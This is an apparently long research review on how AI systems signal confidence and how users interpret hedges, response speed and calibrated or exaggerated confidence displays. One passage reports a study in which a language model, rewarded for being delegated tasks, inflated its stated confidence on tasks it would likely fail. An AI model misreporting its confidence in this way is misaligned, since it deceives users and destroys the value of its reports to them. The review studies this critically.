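GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini are old by now, but models' own confidence signals seem to have changed little. In their review of the evidence on hallucinations, Yona and colleagues found that the AUC of these signals mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, a range that includes the figures for all three models.

Readers don't seem to have become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones either. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people eight hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an answer to each. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers, and four of the eight were right. The participants had finished high school, so they could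 follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems. They earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

People who saw only the answer judged 53.8% of the cases correctly, compared with 58.3% for those who also read an explanation arguing for the answer and 60.4% for those who read the model's full working. When half the answers are right and people judge each one "right" or "wrong", this percentage equals the AUC. Readers of R1's answers so had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.60, very close to what Steyvers and colleagues had found with much weaker models.

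Palod and colleagues conclude that the AI's full working, or an explanation that argues only for its answer, persuades people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures only partly support this. Judging from those figures, seeing the full working raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 76% but hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones, from 53% to 55%. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers to 47%. Each group had about 25 people, so the differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. The finding that no group judged the answers well is firmer.

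The study didn't measure R1's internal confidence, so it can't show the size of the gap between model and reader. But the gap probably persists, since Tao and colleagues found that the wording of GPT-5's plain answers gave no sign of which were wrong.

### The confidence people assume an AI has

People also have expectations about an answer before they read it. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven experiments in which the AI did not state its confidence, and in most of them people judged how confident it seemed. In the first, 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, so the person and the robot were equally accurate and equally fast. On a scale from 0 to 100, people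 rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 and the person's at 45.7.

The difference remained when the researchers replaced the robot with a "computer algorithm" shown without a picture (56.8 against 48.0). It was smaller when the task was to say which of two countries had more people (63.2 against 59.1). There was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

This pattern suggests that people credit AI with more confidence where they expect it to be good at the task. To test this, Colombatto and Fleming had people watch two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then made the two equally accurate without saying so. People still rated the formerly better one as more confident, at 58.9 against 55.1. That gap is less than half the one between robot and person in the first experiment, so beliefs about accuracy may explain only part of the pattern.

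The extra confidence people attributed to the AI shrank as they watched more choices but didn't disappear. The observers misread the AI, which hadn't stated any confidence that could have been managed. If the effect carries over to chatbots, a flat answer would seem surer from a chatbot than from a person who used the same words. The experiments didn't test this, as none of the agents wrote prose. Colombatto and Fleming planned most of the experiments between December 2022 and April 2023, when ChatGPT was new, and people's expectations of AI may have changed since then.

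They report that people also took an algorithm's advice more often than a person's. That result needs rechecking because the published averages, read as log-odds, imply that people switched in most disagreements with either adviser, but the overall rate was only 29.5%. If the analysis counted refusals instead of switches, people took the person's advice more often.

### Speed as a cue

In the same experiments, people thought an agent was more confident when it answered quickly, and speed affected their ratings of the robot more than those of the person. The inference is sensible for people, who usually decide faster when they are sure. But a chatbot's speed depends on things like the length of the answer and how busy its servers are, so it can mislead users even if nobody intends it to.

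With written answers, however, a slower response can look better. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. To save money, the site sometimes reused a stored answer, which appeared in a fraction of a second, while new answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them. The researchers found 265 texts that visitors had voted on in both forms. Leaving out ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once.

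Visitors were also 7 percentage points more likely to call the same text incorrect when it appeared all at once, and 12 points more likely to call it superficial. An instant answer may look as if little work went into it, or may be harder to follow than text that appears at a readable pace. The votes measure preference and not how confident each answer seemed, since an answer can seem both confident and careless.

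Chen and colleagues found that a longer wait did not raise an answer's chance of winning once the answer was appearing gradually, and they could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. A delay before the first word may work differently. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people who waited 2 seconds for an answer to begin rated it as less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds, although the same model wrote all the answers. Trust stayed high at every delay. A developer could add a pause to make a chatbot seem more thoughtful, and users could not tell it from time the model needed.

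## How people respond to hedges that carry no information

A developer can add hedges to an AI system's answers whether or not there is any reason for doubt. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when hedges have no connection to whether an answer is right. In the study, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether the FDA has approved spironolactone for acne (it hasn't). Most participants saw answers attributed to a fictional search assistant, "AI system A". The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and the researchers picked the questions so that four of its answers were right and four were wrong.

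Kim and colleagues showed one group AI answers that all began with a plain "Yes" or "No". For a second group, half of the answers began instead with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, regardless of whether the answers were right. A fourth group never saw the AI. All four groups could search the web or use any other resource. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

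| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Intention to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Belief that it is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |

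People who saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") agreed with the AI less, felt less confident in its answers and wanted to use it less than people who saw no hedges, but they got more questions right. All four differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") changed agreement, confidence and accuracy about half as much, and none of those changes was significant. The two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly from each other on these three measures either, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better is fairly weak. They did differ on intention to use the system, which only first-person hedges lowered.

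Neither kind of hedge significantly changed people's beliefs about the system's competence, honesty or good intentions. Someone can think a system is honest about its doubts and still not want to depend on it. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal".

### Why random hedges improved accuracy

People did better after seeing hedges that told them nothing about which answers were wrong. Caution alone can't explain the improvement. If an AI is right on half of a set of yes-or-no questions, people who always follow it score 50%, and people who reject some of its answers at random also score 50% on average. Doubting the AI helps only if people have a better basis for choosing an answer.

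In this experiment, people could search the web, which was a better source than the AI. Of the people without the AI, 92.9% said they had searched the web, and the group got 74.2% of the questions right. Only 19.1% of those who saw unhedged answers said they had searched. Within the first-person group, reported web searches rose from 23.0% for unhedged answers to 34.1% for hedged ones, and the share of people who said they had used the AI's answer fell from 73.2% to 57.4%. The hedges didn't identify the wrong answers, but they led some people to search the web, and the AI was wrong often enough that even random checks were worthwhile.

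These are self-reports, and people may have overstated how much they checked. Between 64% and 72% said they had read the sources linked in the AI's answers, but only 31–35% clicked on a link. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the sources.

The next table shows the percentage of people's final answers that were correct, separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong.

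| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: unhedged answer | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: hedged answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: unhedged answer | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: hedged answer | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Even after a first-person hedge, people did worse on the AI's wrong answers than those who had never seen the AI.

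The table also suggests that the two kinds of hedge worked differently. In the first-person group ("I'm not sure"), people answered correctly more often when the AI was wrong, even if it hadn't hedged that answer (43.6%, against 33.0% for the AI that never hedged). In the impersonal group ("It's not clear"), people did no better on unhedged wrong answers (32.8%), and the whole improvement came on the hedged ones. First-person hedges may have made people warier of the system in general, and impersonal hedges only of the answers that carried them.

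This would fit a distinction from research on how people talk about uncertainty. Juanchich (2024) separates internal uncertainty, which comes from a speaker's lack of knowledge ("I am uncertain"), from external uncertainty, which comes from the world ("It is likely"). A speaker who lacks knowledge on one question may also lack it on the next, whereas a question with no clear answer reveals little about the speaker. Kim and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked participants why the AI hedged. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed it to the system's own limits, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. But the analysis that separates right from wrong answers was exploratory, and each group had fewer than 100 people, so some of the pattern in the table may be chance.

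### How accurate an AI can be before random hedges do harm

A hedge on a wrong answer can lead someone to correct it, and a hedge on a right answer can put them off it. The balance depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is q, a hedge adds g points to people's accuracy when the AI is wrong, and it costs them l points when the AI is right, then

average change in accuracy = (1 − q) × g − q × l

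and the hedges stop helping when q reaches g / (g + l).

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI's answer was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the answer was right. If the hedges appear equally often on right and wrong answers, the 8.4-point gain and the 3.0-point loss cancel out when the AI is right about 74% of the time (8.4 / (8.4 + 3.0)). Impersonal hedges raised accuracy by 15.2 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 11.7 on right ones, so they break even at about 57%.

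A similar calculation for removing the AI altogether, comparing the group with no AI to the group whose AI didn't hedge, gives a gain of 31.7 points, a loss of 10.6 points and a break-even point of 75%. This is close to the break-even point for first-person hedges, as we would expect if hedges work by sending some people back to their own research. Hedges should then stop helping at about the accuracy where people's own research stops being better than the AI.

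Many chatbots score well above these points on ordinary questions. GPT-4o mini, for example, correctly answered 85% of the full collection of trivia questions that Steyvers and colleagues drew on. If the effects carried over to an AI that was right 85% of the time, a first-person hedge placed at random would lower people's accuracy on the hedged answers by about 1.3 percentage points, and an impersonal one by about 7.7.

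The break-even points are rough. When Kim and colleagues combined right and wrong answers, accuracy was only slightly higher with a hedge than without one (75.7% against 73.6% in the first-person group, 70.3% against 69.4% in the impersonal group), and neither difference was significant. If first-person hedges really lowered accuracy by 5 points instead of 3 when the AI was right, their break-even point would be 63%. People who had found a more accurate AI reliable might also ignore its hedges, which would reduce both the gain when it was wrong and the loss when it was right.

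Comparing whole groups makes hedges look better. Kim and colleagues found that people who sometimes saw hedges did no worse on the AI's right answers than people who never did, which would mean there is no break-even point. That can't hold for an AI that is nearly always right, because almost every change a hedge prompted would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Chatbots' own hedges are slightly better than random at flagging wrong answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones without being asked to express doubt. The hedges were still a poor guide to accuracy, with an AUC of 0.56. Because wrong answers were about 2.2 times as likely to be hedged, the same calculation now puts the break-even points at about 86% for first-person hedges and 74% for impersonal ones. Hedges that closely matched the model's internal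 confidence would raise both points further if that confidence was a good guide to accuracy.

### Hedges on answers that people can't check

If random hedges help by sending people to a better source, they should help less when people have no such source. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* partly tests this. In its puzzle task, 210 people judged an AI's recorded moves, most of them without seeing the board. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time, so people had good reason to be cautious.

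Three of the groups read a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. One group got only the description. For another, the researchers added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the third, they added the same wording wherever the AI model's own estimates, collected separately, were spread over many pieces. On these moves, the estimates predicted whether a move was right no better than chance. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so the hedges carried almost no information.

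| Message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Sound decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges from the model's estimates | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% |

In the last column, a decision is sound if the person accepted a right move or didn't accept a wrong one, with the two cases weighted by how often the AI was right. Accurate hedges improved decisions a great deal, but nearly uninformative ones didn't, even with an AI that was wrong almost two thirds of the time. For moves with these uninformative hedges, acceptance of wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of right moves fell further, from 87% to 49%.

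People already had a fair idea from the description of which moves were right, and the hedge seems to have led them to abandon it. But the fall from 87% to 49% comes from only 13 moves, and the researchers report it without a significance test. Their overall comparisons between this group and the group with no hedges were not significant.

People who didn't accept a move could reject it, say they would ask the AI to explain or verify it, or say they would give a clearer instruction. In a live task, asking about a move would take a few seconds and might lead to a correction if the move was wrong. The experiment ended once people had chosen a response, so it didn't capture any benefit a random hedge might have had by prompting such questions.

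The paper also says that Kim and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy from hedges. This is true of hedged and unhedged answers compared within a group, but they found a significant gain from first-person hedges when they compared groups.

### What people think a hedge is for

Listeners don't always take a hedge as a report of doubt. In *The perceived functions of linguistic risk quantifiers and their effect on risk*, Juanchich, Sirota and Butler (2012) give the example of an adviser who tells a client "it is possible that you will lose your investment". The client may hear this as an estimate of the risk, as tact or as self-protection. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a doctor may say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients often recognise the understatement.

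The reason for a hedge changes what a listener should do. A hedge that expresses real doubt is a reason to check the answer. A tactful hedge may mean the bad news is more likely than it sounds. A hedge that a company attaches to every medical answer for legal protection is no more informative than a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen.

Ulmer and colleagues suggest that people may intuitively see language models as having motives like those of human speakers. Kim and colleagues are among the few to have asked people why they think a system hedges. After the eight questions, they asked the 186 people who had seen hedges, "When and why do you think AI system A expresses uncertainty?" and sorted the written replies by theme.

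- 102 said the system had been unable to answer the particular question, for example because it couldn't find an answer or found conflicting sources.
- Ten said the question itself was hard.
- Five thought the hedge was meant to make users check the answer.
- Three thought the system was programmed to hedge, for instance whenever a certainty score fell below some level.
- A small number, which the paper doesn't specify, gave reasons to do with how the system would look or who would be blamed. One wrote that it hedged "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful". Others suggested that it was protecting its credibility, avoiding responsibility for mistakes, or following a rule about medical advice.

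Most people therefore wrongly took the hedges as sincere. Every hedge was managed, because a random draw had placed it. People who guessed that the hedges came from a certainty score were also wrong, since such hedges would follow the system's internal confidence. Those who suspected image management or legal caution were wrong about the cause but right that it was something other than doubt. None of the replies quoted in the paper suggests that the hedges might be meaningless.

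In the two hedge groups, about 90% of people said they had noticed the AI express uncertainty. People in both groups also leaned towards agreeing that they understood when its answers might be wrong (3.68 out of 5), although the hedges gave no information about this. The group without hedges scored slightly higher, at 3.80. With only eight answers to go on, people in the hedge groups had little chance of finding out that the hedges were random.

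If many people had suspected that the hedges were there for show, they should have rated the system as less honest in the questionnaire. But the average honesty rating was 3.80 without hedges, 3.85 with first-person hedges and 3.90 with impersonal ones. On a similar item about truthfulness, the scores were 3.45, 3.60 and 3.85. Impersonal hedges may even have made the system seem more truthful, although the researchers didn't test individual items, and one such difference among so many could be chance.

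### How far the explanations can be trusted

This is rare direct evidence on whether users suspect that confidence is managed, but it is limited. The question's wording implies that the system had some uncertainty to express, which steers people towards explaining its words as sincere. Asking why the system used those words would have been more neutral. People also answered only after they had finished, so their replies don't show whether anyone thought about motives while deciding whether to follow an answer.

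Kim and colleagues don't report whether the suspicious participants relied on the AI differently, but they note that such explanations may not reduce overreliance. Someone who thinks "I'm not sure" is there for legal reasons has reason to ignore it and follow the answer anyway. In this experiment, where half the answers were wrong and checking was worthwhile, a person who recognized that the hedges carried no information could have ended up worse off than one who believed them.

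The sample also has problems. The researchers recruited online workers in September 2023, when chatbots with web search were new, and people who have since seen thousands of chatbot hedges may be more cynical. The researchers also discarded 252 of 656 responses, many for inattention or for off-topic or copied text. A chatbot probably wrote one of the discarded replies, in which the writer claimed to be unable to access the responses of other AI systems.

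Later studies have tested this indirectly. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of right and made-up answers, and some groups also saw refusals. People who saw refusals did not rate the system's other answers as more accurate than people who saw none did, as they should have if they took refusals as a sign of care. People were also more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, even though they rated the made-up answers as less accurate than the right ones.

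Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from a simulated AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, regardless of how accurate the AI was. A company that tested its wording on users could adopt moderate hedging as its house style just because people liked it. Kim and colleagues warn that someone could also deliberately add hedges to false claims to make them more persuasive.

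Participants in the puzzle experiment weren't asked why the AI had hedged. Kim and colleagues did ask their participants this, but they didn't ask why the AI had sounded so sure in its unhedged answers, half of which were also wrong.

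## The case for exaggerating confidence to help users

People sometimes give good advice too little weight. If they do so predictably, a designer could display more confidence than the AI has and leave users with more accurate beliefs. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this and found that exaggerated confidence improved people's answers. The researchers managed the displayed confidence, choosing it for its effect on users, but their aim was to help those users.

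### Choosing a number for its effect

Suppose a user has no idea which of two answers is right and gives each a 50% chance. A calibrated AI gives one of them 70%. The user should now believe 70%, but moves only halfway towards the advice and ends at 60%. In general,

final belief = starting belief + w × (displayed confidence − starting belief)

where w is the weight the user gives to the advice, here ½. To bring the user to a target belief, the AI has to display

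displayed confidence = starting belief + (target − starting belief) / w

Suppose a user starts at 50%, the right belief is 70%, and the user moves only halfway toward the confidence the AI states. The AI would have to state 50 + 20 / ½ = 90% for the user to arrive at 70%.

The method has limits even in theory. If the AI's calibrated confidence is 80%, the formula gives an impossible 110%. The right number to display also varies by user. A user who started at 60% needs to see 80% to reach 70%, while one who takes numbers at face value will believe a displayed 90%. And if the average weight of ½ comes from half of users adopting the advice completely and the rest ignoring it, displaying 90% produces an average belief of 70% that no user holds.

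The target is uncertain too, because users often know things the AI doesn't. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) argues that the value of AI advice depends partly on how far its evidence overlaps with the user's. Suppose a user thinks the AI's answer has only a 20% chance of being right and again moves halfway toward the displayed confidence. Displaying 70% moves them to 45%, so they keep their own answer, while displaying 90% moves them to 55%, so they switch. If the AI has already taken account of everything the user knows, its answer has a 70% chance of being right, and switching is correct. If the two have independent evidence, the odds multiply (1/4 × 7/3 = 7/12), so the AI's answer has only about a 37% chance of being right, and the exaggeration has led the user to give up a better answer.

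### The experiment

Vodrahalli and colleagues used four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, identifying the city in a photo, spotting sarcasm in Reddit comments and judging from census data whether someone had a high income. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the "AI" advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their mark. The advice was actually the average answer of an earlier group of people. Its calibration error was 0.074, so the researchers considered it roughly calibrated.

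They first collected data with the original, unexaggerated advice.

| Task | People before advice | People after advice | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Incomes | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

The AI's advice helped on every task, but people still did worse than if they had always taken its answer. They adjusted their responses on only about half of the questions.

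The researchers used this data to train two small neural networks. One predicted whether a person would respond to the advice at all, and the other how far they would move if they did. The inputs included the person's starting confidence, the AI's confidence, whether the two agreed, and details such as age and education. The researchers then searched for the display that would produce the best final answers from these simulated people, using a curve of the form

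displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β))

A is the AI's original confidence in its chosen answer, expressed as log-odds, and α and β are the parameters to fit. With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed confidence is the same as the original. With α = 1 and β = 1, 60% becomes 80%, 80% becomes 92%, and a confidence barely above 50% becomes 73%. The curve never changes which answer the AI recommends or the order of its advice from least to most confident. The best-fitting curve had a large β, apparently because people tended to ignore weak advice.

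New participants then saw either the original or the exaggerated advice. Among Americans, the exaggerated advice improved accuracy more than the original did on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, who did only two of the tasks, final accuracy with the exaggerated advice was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The combined improvement was statistically significant.

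The accuracy figure given to participants weakens the case for exaggeration. The researchers told them that the advice was about 80% accurate, but on paintings and cities, where it helped most, it was right about 90% and 87% of the time. Exaggerated confidence may have partly made up for the understated figure, and giving people the true figure might have provided some of the same benefit.

A follow-up tested 100 people on the painting task. Adjusted for people's starting answers, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the original advice, 28.5 points with the exaggerated curve, and 29.1 points when the marker always sat near the end of the scale, however sure the AI was. That last display worked as well as the exaggerated curve, although it showed only which answer the AI chose. The benefit therefore seems to come from getting people to follow a more accurate adviser, not from helping them understand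 how sure it is.

Participants never learned which answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that the confidence was too high. Vodrahalli and colleagues do not report whether anyone noticed, or suspected that someone had raised it deliberately.

### Why calibration may not be enough

A theoretical result seems at first to strengthen the case for exaggerating confidence. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that a perfectly calibrated AI can leave a sensible user unable to make the best decisions. A sensible user here is one who never trusts a prediction less because the AI's confidence in it, or their own, is higher.

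Suppose an AI estimates the chance that each of 200 patients has a disease. A doctor has also examined them, and for each patient is either doubtful or fairly sure that they have it. The doctor wants to treat patients who are more likely to be ill than not.

| Doctor's own view | AI states 60% | AI states 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 30 of 50 ill | 10 of 25 ill |
| Fairly sure | 30 of 50 ill | 70 of 75 ill |

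The AI is calibrated, since 60 of the 100 patients it rates 60% likely to be ill are ill, as are 80 of the 100 it rates at 80%. But the doctor is doubtful about 25 of the patients rated at 80%, perhaps after noticing an old scar that looks like disease on a scan, and 15 of those 25 are healthy. The best policy is to treat everyone except those 25, which is right for 145 of the 200 patients. A doctor who treats doubtful cases at 60% will naturally treat them at 80% too, and be right for only 140.

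The remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the user's own confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The doubtful doctor would then see 40% instead of 80% for those 25 patients and could safely act on it. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe the result similarly, as showing that ordinary calibration falls short when the user has information that the AI lacks. The theorem grew out of the puzzle that Vodrahalli and colleagues had raised, but it supports more specific calibration, not exaggeration. Every number the doctor sees would still be accurate for the cases it covers. The practical drawback is that the system has to ask for the user's view before it gives its own.

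The measured benefit is small so far. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a card game in which 703 people saw 21 of 65 cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and revised the guess after seeing a calibrated AI's confidence. In the group where the AI's confidence fitted worst with people's own, adjusting it in this way raised the rate of best guesses by about two percentage points. The evidence was strong for people whose first guess was the best one and weak for the others.

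### When exaggeration stops helping

Exaggerating confidence helps only users who would otherwise give the AI's advice too little weight. Some users still underweight it. In a question-answering contest described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of the chances to adopt the AI's right answer, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But in a study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read chatbot explanations already overestimated how often the models answered multiple-choice questions correctly, and exaggeration would have made that worse.

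The AI also has to be clearly better than the user. The simulations in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) indicate that accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. This may explain why two experiments with city photos had opposite results. The AI that Vodrahalli and colleagues used was about 17 points more accurate than people on their own, and exaggeration helped. In the Singapore experiments by Li and colleagues, the AI's lead was only about five points, and inflated scores reduced the benefit of its advice.

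Even where users underweight advice on average, the weight they give it varies. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) found that people followed an AI much less often when they were confident in their own answer. In the model in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an adviser can steer a client exactly to a target only if it knows whether the client will also consult another AI. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that users can also adapt to confidence signals. If the user in the first example learns that 90% really means 70%, they will move halfway to 70% and end at 60% again. The designer could raise the displayed confidence further, but only up to 100%.

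Whether an AI should overstate or understate its confidence also depends on the goal. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, first with feedback, then with an AI's predictions, and finally alone. The AI was about 94% accurate. Among people who had seen it understate its confidence, calibration error fell by 0.046. Calibration did not improve among people who had seen calibrated probabilities or only the AI's verdicts. Seeing understated confidence made people's judgments less extreme in general, but did not teach them which cells were hard to judge. An AI may therefore need to understate its confidence to teach people to judge their own uncertainty, even if overstating it gets them to follow its advice in the moment.

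### When the system has its own aims

The argument also assumes that whoever sets the displayed confidence wants what the user wants. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies what a language model does when this assumption fails, though no one seems to have closely repeated the exaggeration experiment with a chatbot. In the game, a user hears how confident an AI agent says it is, then decides whether to give it a task. The agent earns a fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails, but failures can damage its reputation.

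Their mathematical analysis shows why honesty is unstable. A user who believes the agent is honest will blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent can exaggerate without hurting its reputation. When the researchers had a language model play the agent and told the model its true chance of success, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

They also gave the model real mathematics questions. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy doubled, from 0.096 when they asked it directly to 0.192 in the game. The difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers fell by half, from 0.285 to 0.139. The second change matters more to a wary user, who could undo a known curve like the one Vodrahalli and colleagues used but can't recover a distinction the system no longer makes. Arghal and colleagues estimate that the model's reporting in the simpler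 game destroyed 68% of what the user could have gained from delegating, and that 71% of this loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how the model exaggerated. The user in these calculations was a mathematical rule, so the figures don't show how real people would respond.

### Consent, honesty and the choice of display

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead users, and say they are not proposing the method for practical use. Later in the paper, however, they argue that the method could be deployed with an accurate enough model of human behaviour, and compare it to a nudge.

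People sometimes choose to be misled for their own good, as when they set a clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late, but they know about the change and can subtract the ten minutes when it matters. Users can't make that correction if an AI secretly adds 20 points to its stated confidence. They may repeat the number to a colleague who gives advice its full weight, or use it to decide whether to pay for a second opinion. Telling users about the change would remove the deception, but might also remove the benefit, since they could then correct for it.

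The best reply is that no display of confidence is neutral. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) collects guidelines that advise designers to turn confidence values into categories, rankings or suggested actions, and generally to avoid showing results when confidence is low. The format also affects behaviour. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual tokens (words or parts of words) in a language model's output made people agree with the model more, while marking the uncertainty of relations made them click on links or search the web less often. Showing a calibrated percentage is also a design choice, and if users predictably misread the percentage, the designer shares responsibility for the result.

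Nizri and colleagues take this reasoning furthest. Research on how people weigh probabilities suggests that they treat 90% as if it were about 79%, and 10% as if it were about 17%. To offset this, the researchers adjusted calibrated forecasts, showing about 90% when the calibrated forecast was 80%. People's decisions about rain and loans then correlated more strongly with the forecasts. The study didn't measure whether those decisions were better, and stretching the numbers towards the extremes could have strengthened the correlation by itself.

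The reply justifies paying attention to how users read a display, but it doesn't justify a false percentage. "90%" has a public meaning that anyone can check against a record of outcomes, whether it is shown as a number or a bar chart. A hedge, however, has little meaning beyond what readers take from it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats each phrase as a spread of probabilities that readers might perceive, and rewrites answers so that the wording conveys calibrated confidence. Because readers take "possible" to mean less than an even chance, a chatbot can avoid the word for an even chance without overstating anything. Under a similar condition for numbers, proposed in the white-blood-cell study, the calibrated probability should stay available to users and any altered version should be openly labelled.

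## Whether people learn to correct for misleading confidence

A user who has learned that a chatbot is usually right about 70% of the time when it says it is "90% sure" can correct for this without knowing who set the figure or why. People can learn to do this quickly if they find out right away whether each answer was correct and if stated confidence is closely tied to accuracy. Without that feedback, an AI system that has been wrong four times in a row can still persuade people about as often as one that has been right every time.

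### Fifty answers with immediate feedback

In *Learning to Trust*, 200 people judged whether an AI was right using only its stated confidence. On each of 50 trials, they watched coloured dots for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged the AI "correct" or "wrong", learned immediately whether their judgement was right, and earned one cent if it was. There were always equal numbers of each colour, so the dots didn't help, and people could succeed only by working out what the confidence figures meant.

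The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the AI. All four were right half the time and differed only in how their confidence related to their accuracy.

| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, first ten trials | People's accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
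| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People who had the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. Feedback taught them which answers to doubt, and by the end they accepted only 19% of the wrong ones and 92% of the right ones. Telling people that their AI was overconfident worked much less well in Li and colleagues' city-photo experiments, where people then accepted less of both its good and its bad advice.

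The task made this correction unusually easy to learn, though. The confidence scores for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped, so an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, and the AUC works out to over 0.99. The overconfident AI was right about 1% of the time when it stated 60% confidence and about 95% of the time when it stated 80%. People only had to find a cut-off between 70% and 80% and believe the answers above it.

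Real models' confidence signals are much weaker, with AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. If the scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and the AI is right half the time, even a perfect learner with such a signal could tell whether an answer was right only 64% to 77% of the time. Learning would probably be slower too, because a sensible cut-off would often be wrong and people might abandon it.

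The reversed AI was the hardest to learn from. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people who had it were right no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. The researchers call these people non-learners, but the label is rough because someone who had learned to judge 70% of the answers correctly would still score 60% or lower about 23% of the time by chance.

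### How one confident mistake changes a person's trust

The researchers explain the learning with a model with two changing parts. *Baseline trust*, b, is how much a person believes the AI regardless of the confidence it states. *Sensitivity*, w, is how much the stated confidence affects that belief. The model combines them in log odds. The log odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%.

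log odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log odds of stated confidence

A person with b = 0 and w = 1 takes stated confidence at face value. Someone with w = 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative w treats high confidence as a sign of error.

After each answer, the person compares what happened with what they expected. The prediction error is 1 minus perceived accuracy if the AI was right, and 0 minus perceived accuracy if it was wrong. A learning rate, α, sets how much of the error goes into the new beliefs:

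new b = b + α × error

new w = w + α × error × log odds of stated confidence

People's estimated starting values were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they thought an answer given at 50% confidence had about a 65% chance of being right. Suppose the AI now states 90% confidence and is wrong, and the learning rate is 0.18 for both b and w.

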